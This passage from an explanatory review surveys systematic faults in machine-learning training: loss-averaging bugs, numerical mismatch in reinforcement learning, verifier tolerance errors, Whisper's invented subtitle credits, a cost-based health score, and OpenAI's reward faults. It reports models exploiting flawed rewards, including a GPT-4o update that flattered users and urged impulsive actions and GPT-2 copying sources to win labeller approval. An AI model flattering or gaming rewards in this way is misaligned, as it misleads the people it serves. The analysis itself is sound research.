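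Effects on accuracy have been small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same performance trends after some of its experiments were repeated with the repaired formula. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested several versions of the formula on a model with 1 billion weights, including one whose only change was to replace L with a constant. After 80 training steps, the versions' average scores on school mathematics ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same version differed by up to 1.8 points. Hou concludes that these choices mattered little at this scale. In the standard run, though, answers averaged only 106 to 136 tokens, so the fault had little variation in length to act on.

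The repair also makes updates noisier, according to *VL Norm* (2025) and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Suppose answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens carry equally useful information on average, but the variance of the random error in each answer's contribution is proportional to its length. An update that gives both answers full weight then has 74% more random error, relative to the useful signal, than one that divides each contribution by length. Dividing by length is the wrong way to maximise the average reward, but it does reduce the influence of the noisiest contributions.

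*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) raises another objection to giving every token equal weight. If a group contains two right answers of 200 tokens each and two wrong answers of 800 tokens each, the wrong answers supply 80% of the tokens and so have most of the influence on the update. The paper concludes that neither equal weight per token nor equal weight per answer is fully satisfactory.

### An average of averages

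A similar mistake affected ordinary training on text. Developers often want to base each update on more text than fits in a processor's memory. They split the batch into parts, calculate the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each part, add up the gradients and only then update the model. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, for example, uses four parts of eight texts each in place of one batch of 32. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

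The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token. If part j has a total loss of S_j over n_j tokens, and there are k parts, the faulty formula averages the parts' averages:

(S_1/n_1 + S_2/n_2 + ... + S_k/n_k) / k.

The correct formula divides the total loss by the total number of tokens:

(S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_k) / (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_k).

Suppose one part of a batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The correct average is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1, but the average of the two means is 1.5. Each token in the short part gets a weight of 0.05 and each token in the long part about 0.0056, a ratio of nine to one. The error gives too much weight to short texts and to any longer text in the same part. It disappears if all parts have the same number of tokens, but *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr,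 2024) points out that texts for training language models vary in length.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits one programmer with discovering the fault in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes training software, reproduced the fault by splitting batches of 16 texts into different numbers of parts. The reported loss rose with the number of parts. More precise addition did not help, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors were the cause. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which identified the division as the cause. They also matched after Unsloth put the division back in its correct form.

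Unsloth also proves that the faulty loss is always too high, but only by assuming that every text has the same total loss regardless of length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the means in the example are swapped, so that the long part has a mean loss of 2 and the short part 1, the correct average is 1.9 and the faulty one is still 1.5.

Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is widely used for training, announced a fix the next day in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). Its new code adds up the losses and divides once by the total number of tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models, traces a training problem largely to the same fault and notes that the fault also arises when several processors average their losses separately. The Tulu developers added up the losses without dividing and adjusted the size of the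 updates to suit.

The averaging fault had a small effect on a model's abilities in the best available test. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They repaired the averaging fault and an unrelated fault in the DeepSpeed library, separately and together, and ran each version three times. The DeepSpeed fault kept the gradient from only the first part of each batch.

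| Repairs to the training program | Average score on six tests | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0.8 |
| Averaging fault | 49.1% | 0.9 |
| Discarded gradients | 53.4% | 0.4 |
| Both | 54.0% | 0.2 |
| Independently written program | 53.8% | 0.1 |

Repairing the averages added 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other, which is close to the variation between runs. It also made the training loss less erratic. The fully repaired program matched the independent one, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct.

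Discarding gradients did far more damage than the incorrect averages, although it probably introduced no lasting bias, because the first part of a shuffled batch is much like any other part. Losing data at random can therefore do more harm than a systematic error in weighting it.

Several papers had reported that new methods of combining worked solutions with reinforcement learning beat the usual method of using one and then the other. Limozin and colleagues showed that the two faults had weakened the usual method in many of those comparisons. With the faults fixed, it beat the best of the new methods by 3.8 points on mathematics tests. When Limozin and colleagues wrote in April 2026, two other popular training programs still contained the averaging fault.

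### When generation and training disagree about probabilities

In reinforcement learning, developers usually run the same model in two programs. One is built to generate answers quickly, and the other calculates the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round intermediate results at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer.

Let p(y) be the probability of answer y in the training program and q(y) its probability in the generating program. The correct update averages

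A(y) × gradient of log p(y)

over answers that occur with probability p(y). The faulty version averages the same quantity over answers that occur with probability q(y). To correct it exactly, a developer can multiply each term by p(y)/q(y), a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose two correct methods each have a probability of 40% in the training program, but because of rounding, the generating program uses the first for 42% of its answers and the second for 38%. Without a correction, training reinforces the first method about 11% more than the second. Weighting the first method's answers by 40/42 and the second's by 40/38 would restore the balance.

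The differences per token are tiny, but they multiply over an answer. If the generating program overestimates each token's probability by 0.1%, the probability of a 1,000-token answer is too high by a factor of 2.7. If the differences are equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the answer's probability is typically off by about 3%.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the mismatch to BF16, the usual format for storing numbers in 16 bits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, while in FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.00098. The wider gap makes BF16 more sensitive to the order of a calculation. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1 in BF16, because each sum rounds back down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. In FP16, both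 orders give about 1.0059.

To test whether this matters, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A reliable training method should bring accuracy on such problems close to 100%. They tried GRPO without the division by length, so the fault in that step could not have affected the results.

| Number format and correction | Highest accuracy on the training problems | Later course of training |
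|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% in two training programs | Collapse |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapse |
| BF16, correction for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | about 99% | Stable |

The format made little difference to a finished model. Before this training, the same model scored 22.6% on a set of competition problems with BF16 and 20.1% with FP16. The rounding errors became serious only when training used the outputs repeatedly.

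In a further test that supports this explanation, Qi and colleagues kept BF16 in the training program but increased the precision of the generating program. Training stayed stable for longer, and with 32-bit numbers for generation it did not collapse, although generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 also improved stability in models of other sizes and designs, including one with 30 billion weights.

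GRPO's usual safeguard does not catch this error. It limits how far a token's probability can move from its earlier value, but the training program calculates both values, so the comparison leaves out the probability calculated by the generating program. The safeguard does work against a related problem, training on old answers. When Hou trained on answers that the model had written up to 32 updates earlier, performance fell by 3.5 to 6.3 points without such a limit but did not fall measurably with one.

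FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers, so small gradients can become zero unless the software temporarily multiplies them by a large factor. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may pose further difficulties. Developers also have an incentive to use even less precise formats, which are faster. *FP8-RL* (2026), which describes a system based on 8-bit numbers, lists other remedies, such as importance sampling and making the two programs' calculations match exactly.

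### A tolerance that grows with the answer

Verifiers for mathematics often allow a small difference between an answer and the reference, because "0.333" may be an acceptable way to write one-third. A relative tolerance allows a fixed fraction of the reference r. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier accepts an answer a if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

When the reference answer is a whole number, the verifier should accept only an exact match. A tolerance of 0.01% of the reference allows wrong answers once the reference reaches 10,000. When the reference is 9,999, the tolerance is 0.9999 and the verifier rejects 10,000. When the reference is 10,000, the tolerance is exactly 1 and the verifier accepts 10,001. When the reference is a million, the verifier accepts any answer within 100 of it.

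Gupta and Joshi's review of verifier errors, *Where the Verifier Fails*, mentions this fault and cites an audit by Xin (2026). Xin tested four verifiers on answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three rejected all of them. The fourth, which used the relative tolerance, rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate of 16% doesn't show this threshold.

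A developer who tests only with right answers could easily overlook the fault. The earlier figures on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms also come from Xin's audit. The verifier with the tolerance failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of those answers but accepted all the others, so its judgements looked perfect on this test.

The three verifiers that rejected every off-by-one answer show that the fault is avoidable, though this is weaker evidence than a test that changes only the tolerance in the same verifier.

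Xin trained no models, and Gupta and Joshi cite no training runs with this verifier, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments with sums. Accepting near misses made one model collapse in those experiments, but not when the margin was only 0.01%, the relative tolerance in Xin's audit. However, those sums had decimal answers, and a model that often miscounts by one might benefit more from the tolerance.

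### Which faults training reinforced

Training reinforces a fault if its updates to the model increase the fault's later effect. The clearest case is the numerical mismatch between the two programs. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch grew before every collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave the same tokens a probability near 0. In stable runs, the mismatch stayed within bounds. Qi and colleagues suspect that the updates drive the growth, but say that this needs further confirmation.

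Length normalisation could reinforce itself in a similar way. If wrong answers grow from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the penalty per token halves, which weakens the pressure against further growth. Liu and colleagues observed lengthening consistent with this, but they changed two parts of the formula at once, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation. Rising accuracy also counteracts the feedback, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to penalise.

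In ordinary training on text, the averaging fault persisted but did not grow, because its strength depends on the lengths of the texts, which the model cannot change. In reinforcement learning the model writes the texts, so their lengths can shift during training, and so can the strength of the fault. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that splitting a batch can even reverse the balance between short and long answers.

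The tolerance fault would probably persist rather than grow. A model cannot make the reference larger, and an answer that is off by one earns no more than the right answer, so training stops correcting the mistake but does not encourage it. By contrast, the reversed reward sign of 2019, described in a later section, directly rewarded the outputs that people had rated worst.

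## Deployed systems: invented transcripts and a health score trained on cost

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper sometimes writes text when nobody is speaking. For example, it may transcribe a few seconds of music or room noise as "thanks for watching". The likely cause is a systematic error in its training labels, but outsiders have to infer this from the finished models because OpenAI has not published the training data.

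### How captions could teach a recogniser to write over silence

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained Whisper. They collected 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts, cut it into 30-second segments, and paired each segment with the text that fell within its time span. The model learned to produce this text from the audio, and to produce a special marker instead of words for segments without speech.

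This works only if segments without speech also have no text. Many videos end with music, and their caption files may display a credit such as "Subtitles by" and a name while it plays. Training then treats the credit as the correct transcript of the music. Radford and colleagues filtered out many machine-made transcripts. They also inspected large sources with high error rates by hand, found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of step with the audio, and removed the poor sources. But a credit typed by a person would pass a filter for machine-made text.

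Such mistakes are systematic because the same kinds of sound and the same kinds of credit occur together in many videos. They may have become more influential because Radford and colleagues used only a sample of the segments without speech. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such segments, 100 have a credit. If developers identify silence by the absence of text and keep one blank segment in ten, they are left with 90 blank segments and all 100 credits. The share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 53%, and a model that learns the most common label will write a credit. The paper does not say how the developers identified silent segments or how many they kept.

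### The evidence for this cause

The best evidence that the invented phrases come from training data is their wording. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "subtitles by the amara org community" in transcripts of recordings without speech, and attributed them to training on video transcripts. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, lists similar phrases in other languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

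*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) reports that other researchers found Whisper had invented the line "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("Subtitles by SWISS TXT") over a Swiss broadcaster's title music. SWISS TXT subtitles much of that broadcaster's output. Akeret calls the invented credit strong circumstantial evidence that Whisper's training data included Swiss broadcasts. When he built his own collection from such broadcasts, he had to discard 2,362 clips because their text contained credits, music cues or similar notes. *MOSEL* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports videos without speech in a large public collection of captioned YouTube videos. These collections show that subtitle files often contain text that nobody spoke, but not that Whisper trained on those particular files.

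Radford and colleagues document a closely related fault. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, nearly always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names that the audio did not reveal. Brief further training on transcripts without names stopped the guessing. The developers could inspect the data and test the fix, so the cause is much better established than for the credits.

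According to a frequently cited news report, OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for its language model GPT-4. If so, some of the text that Whisper invented may have entered GPT-4's training data. But the report doesn't show that Whisper itself was trained on YouTube captions.

Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, probably contributes too. It predicts each token partly from the preceding ones, so it can write fluent text even when the audio gives it almost no information. That explains why Whisper writes anything at all, while the captions would explain why it so often writes a credit. The most common invention, "thank you", fits either explanation, since people often say it in ordinary speech.

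### Invented passages in recordings of speech

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

Invented passages often changed between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in the first run and one about egg wash in the second. In total, 187 segments (1.4%) had invented text in at least one of their two transcripts.

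Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts containing invented text to be harmful. Some described violence. For example, Whisper added a passage about killings to a speaker's story about a boy and an umbrella. Others contained invented names, family relationships or illnesses, or added web links and thanks to viewers.

The 1.4% is a minimum, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" are probably the most likely to repeat exactly, so the study may undercount them most.

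Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses are the reason, since 41% of the first group's audio contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% of the second group's. Their statistical model suggests that pauses explain only part of the difference. With other factors held constant, increasing the share of audio without a detectable voice from 15% to 41% raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Aphasia itself is associated with a further 44% increase in the odds, although that estimate is less certain.

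When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain most of this drop, because 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to a Whisper update the month before.

The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But this comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen the segments because Whisper had failed on them. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) also contradicts their conclusion, reporting that three recognisers from other developers produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings.

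### Recordings without any speech

Inventions are far more common when a recording contains no speech. Barański and colleagues collected 301,317 files of animal sounds, machines, artificial noise and silence, and removed any that might include voices or music. The large-v3 version of Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs.

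The invented phrase depended little on the particular sound. When the researchers shortened or extended 200 of the recordings, at most 31% of the inventions matched the original recording's. Length strongly affected how often Whisper invented text, which it did for 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions.

Zolkepli tested three downloadable OpenAI models, including turbo, which has a smaller decoder. The table shows how often each model output words.

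| Audio without speech | Clips | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

The newer models do somewhat better, but all three still wrote at least a punctuation mark for every clip. Some of the music may contain singing, so the last row is more reliable. The fault is widespread, since users download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from one site alone.

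### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates of invented text in Whisper's transcripts range from about 1% to 100%, mostly because researchers measure different things. Koenecke and colleagues counted inventions in short segments of speech, while the higher figures come from audio that contains no speech. Longer recordings of speech are also more likely to contain an invention. If 1.4% of ten-second segments contain one, independently of one another, about 16% of two-minute recordings will contain at least one. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, found an invented sentence in 4 of 16 transcripts of mock clinical interviews.

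For audio without speech, the rate of invented text depends partly on whether researchers use Whisper's filter. The filter discards text when the "no speech" marker has a probability above 60%. Radford and colleagues found this probability unreliable on its own, so they combined it with the probability the model assigns to its text. A phrase the model has learned well may pass this test even when the audio is silent.

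*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counts the text that remained after filtering. Zolkepli apparently ran the models without the filter, and notes that some popular programs for running Whisper leave it out. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives another rate for audio without speech. All figures below are for large-v3.

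| Study | Audio without speech | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | 40% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 environmental sounds | 44% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | 76% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 sounds from the FSD50K collection | 21% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Their full test set | 87% |
| Zolkepli, words only | 1,168 sounds from FSD50K | 90% |
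| Zolkepli, any output | The same 1,168 sounds | 100% |

The two studies that used FSD50K reported rates of 21% and 90%, which shows how large the effect of the filter might be, but they selected different clips from the collection. The 21% is also slightly suspect, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report exactly the same figure, 21.35%, for a much smaller version of Whisper.

Some studies count only words, while others count any output, even a full stop. Zolkepli claims that this choice can change a published rate more than tenfold. In his own results for the OpenAI models, it changes the rate by a factor of 1.7 at most, so other differences must account for most of the range.

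The source of the recordings matters more. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 either wrote words when no speech was detectable or repeated a token at least six times in a row. He found such failures in 55% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, but in only 0.4% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos. GigaSpeech's creators had kept only the parts with speech, which removed most of the silence and music. A developer who tests only on collections like GigaSpeech will rarely see these failures.

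### Whether student models inherit the fault

Developers also use Whisper's transcripts as pseudo-labels to train other speech recognisers. Zolkepli's examples include Distil-Whisper, a version of Whisper that needs less compute to run, and NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2. Gaido and colleagues have released large-v3's transcripts of 441,000 hours of speech in European languages for the same purpose.

Developers often filter out transcripts that contain invented text before they train a student model. Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the fault without correcting the behaviour. If Whisper writes "thanks for watching" over music, the filter discards the clip, but the student would need that clip paired with an empty transcript to learn to write nothing. Instead, the student trains almost entirely on clear speech with good transcripts.

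This argument shows that filtering does not teach a student to write nothing, but not that the student will copy its teacher's inventions. A student that starts from a copy of the teacher's weights may well keep producing these inventions, because the filtered data don't correct them. A student that starts from random weights could learn to write "thanks for watching" over music only from examples the filter missed. It might still write text over noise, but there is less reason to expect the same phrases.

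So far, researchers have argued for this inheritance without measuring it. Zolkepli tested none of the student models he names. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that Distil-Whisper is less prone than Whisper to inventing text in long recordings. This counts against simple inheritance, although long recordings of speech are a different test from silence. Zolkepli also notes that Canary-1B-v2's developers added audio without speech to its training data, so at least one of his examples could have learned the right response.

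Filtering Whisper's transcripts can greatly improve a student's accuracy on speech. Gaido and colleagues trained recognisers for Maltese, on which Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 80.8%. A student trained on a few hours of human transcripts plus Whisper's transcripts had an error rate of 39.4%, and removing invented text and text in other languages from Whisper's transcripts lowered this to 23.8%. The researchers did not test the students on silence. To test directly whether students inherit Whisper's inventions, one could train two students on the same recordings, one with the filter and one without, and compare both with Whisper on audio without speech.

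### Training on silence and on the same phrases spoken aloud

To correct Whisper itself, Zolkepli trained large-v3 further on silence, music and noise with empty transcripts, and on some ordinary speech. He also listed 40,891 phrases that Whisper invents, in 100 languages, and used speech synthesis to make recordings of the more common ones. In a recording of "thanks for watching", that phrase is the correct transcript, so the model can learn to write it only when someone says it.

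He tried 33 training configurations, each with and without the 22,845 synthetic recordings. The table shows the configuration that produced his preferred model.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes words on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Recovers phrases that a voice says | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
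| Average character error rate in 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

On room noise, the preferred model wrote words for 1 of 42 clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). But the rate on real recordings was still 47.8%, and the model also became less accurate in other languages.

Without the spoken phrases, the same configuration produced a model that wrote less but missed much more real speech. An existing Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added audio without speech to its training, also missed much of the speech. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. Across Zolkepli's configurations, models trained with the spoken phrases wrote fewer words when there was no speech in 31 of 33 comparisons and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

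The model probably dropped speech because 77% of the clips in the mix without spoken phrases had an empty transcript, so it learned to favour an empty output even for speech. The synthetic recordings lowered the share of empty transcripts to 47%. But any other 22,845 recordings of speech would have lowered it equally, so the experiment does not show that the particular phrases mattered. A third mix, with the same number of ordinary sentences instead, would test whether they did.

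Training on silence need not reduce accuracy on ordinary speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports that its method cut inventions by more than 80% with no loss of recognition accuracy. According to Akeret, the method retrained only the three decoder components responsible for most of the inventions. However, a model that scores well on ordinary speech might still fail to transcribe "thanks for watching" when someone actually says it.

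Zolkepli's results need independent confirmation. He is the sole author of the preprint, works for the Malaysian company Scicom, and designed both the remedy and the tests. He ran each configuration once and chose the best of 66 models by their test scores, which tends to favour lucky results. Synthetic voices produced both the training and test phrases. The preferred model also makes slightly more than 4.0% word errors, which he describes as the most anyone would accept in a product.

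Users can also prevent many inventions without retraining the model. In Barański and colleagues' test on speech surrounded by noise, Whisper's word error rate was 105%. It fell to 8% when a separate program first removed the parts without speech, and to 6.5% when the researchers also deleted repeated passages and known inventions. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered the decoder's internal calculations when a recording seemed to contain no speech. This cut the rate of inventions on environmental sounds from 44% to 8%, but it can also reject real speech, which happened in up to 10% of recordings in one setting.

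### A health score that predicts cost

A fault can do widespread harm without growing or passing to another model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program, which affected millions of patients, predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need.

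Cost is a poor measure of need when people have unequal access to care. At the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

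The error was choosing cost as the label, and it would have been there even if every cost record was correct. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the disparity more faithfully, and testing the predictions against other patients' costs would not have revealed it. The auditors found it by comparing the scores with separate information about patients' health.

An example with invented figures shows how such a label can have a large effect. Suppose a health system spends $10,000 per unit of severity on White patients and $7,000 on Black patients. If patients qualify for help at a predicted cost of $42,000, a White patient needs a severity of 4.2 and a Black patient a severity of 6. If severity has the same distribution in both groups, and the number of patients falls by 63% with each further unit, then 1.5% of White patients qualify but only 0.25% of Black patients. With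 a cut-off of $14,000, the figures would be 25% and 14%. The same bias in the score produces a larger relative difference in who gets help when the cut-off is stricter.

Changing the label from cost to severity would remove the gap in this example, because both groups would then have to reach the same severity. In practice, the benefit depends on how well the new label measures illness. A count of recorded diagnoses, for instance, would still understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor.

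## Developers' reports of training faults

Outsiders have to infer why Whisper outputs subtitle credits when given music, but OpenAI has published accounts of three other faults, which it traced to the rewards it used in training. Some of these accounts establish the cause more firmly than others.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then raised the predicted rating, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For a continuation y, the quantity to maximise was

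R(y) = r(y) − b log(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Here r(y) is the predicted rating, p(y) and p₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to y, and b is the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent because the original model assigns almost no probability to gibberish.

During the project, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this mistake would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model produced fluent text of the kind the reward was meant to discourage most. Neither account shows the code, but the description makes sense if one reversal affected the whole of R, including the penalty, and the other restored the penalty's correct sign.

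An example with invented numbers shows why both reversals mattered. Suppose friendly text is rated 2 and makes up half of the original model's output. Sexually explicit text is rated −3 and makes up one output in 1,000, while gibberish is rated −1 and makes up one in a trillion. The table gives the score of a model that writes only one of these kinds of text, with b = 0.2.

| What training maximises | Friendly text | Explicit text | Gibberish |
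|---|---|---|---|
| Rating minus penalty (correct) | 1.9 | −4.4 | −6.5 |
| The same with the whole sign reversed | −1.9 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Reversed rating, penalty restored | −2.1 | 1.6 | −4.5 |

Training moves the model towards the highest score in the row. When the sign of the whole score is reversed, the penalty becomes a bonus for improbable text, so gibberish scores highest. Once the second reversal restores the penalty, the highest score goes to fluent text that people dislike.

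The labellers correctly followed their instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. But the fault made training favour low-rated text, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage. Accurate ratings made the outcome worse, because they identified the worst text precisely.

The team was asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and his co-authors suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that stops the production line at Toyota.

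The cause is well established, since the developers had the code and the outcome follows from the formula. But the case provides little evidence about how small errors grow. Though the slip in the code may have been tiny, the error in the reward was as large as it could be, because the slip reversed every rating.

A subtler fault in the same project came from the labellers, whose instructions for judging summaries penalised inaccuracy but not copying. During this training, the share of sentences in GPT-2's summaries that were copied word for word from the source rose from about 8% to about 98% for news articles and from 4% to 71% for Reddit posts.

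Copying makes it easy to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before. However, the labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones that people had written, a preference the researchers did not share. OpenAI suspects that the labellers saved time by choosing the copied summaries. If so, copying triggered a systematic error in the labels, and training made copying more than ten times as frequent.

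### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts of the update that the company published within days.

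The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included newer data. In its second account, OpenAI says it believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings contain a systematic error that training can exploit.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer initially scores 0.10 more than a flattering one, and that each of two changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.06. The honest answer still leads by 0.04 after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.02 after both, so training makes flattery steadily more common.

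Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures probably had the same fault as the new reward, since a model that has learned to win approval by agreeing will also win it in a trial. Similarly, a test set with the same wrong labels as the training set would not reveal the errors a model had learned from them.

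OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to users' reactions and released the update.

By Sunday, 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for flattery before releases and treat behaviour problems as a reason to withhold a model.

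OpenAI's return to an earlier version with more balanced answers is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then in its second account tentatively blamed several changes together. It published no rates of flattery for the whole update or for its separate parts, so the role of the thumbs-up reward is a plausible explanation from people with access to the training rather than a measured effect.

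### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI published figures on ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

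The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response.

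The company then used its programming agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to the model's ordinary behaviour.

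OpenAI also suggests that the habit could have grown stronger because developers reuse some of a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to avoid mentioning creatures. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice and allowed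 creatures only where "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

### Measurements and inferences in the goblin case

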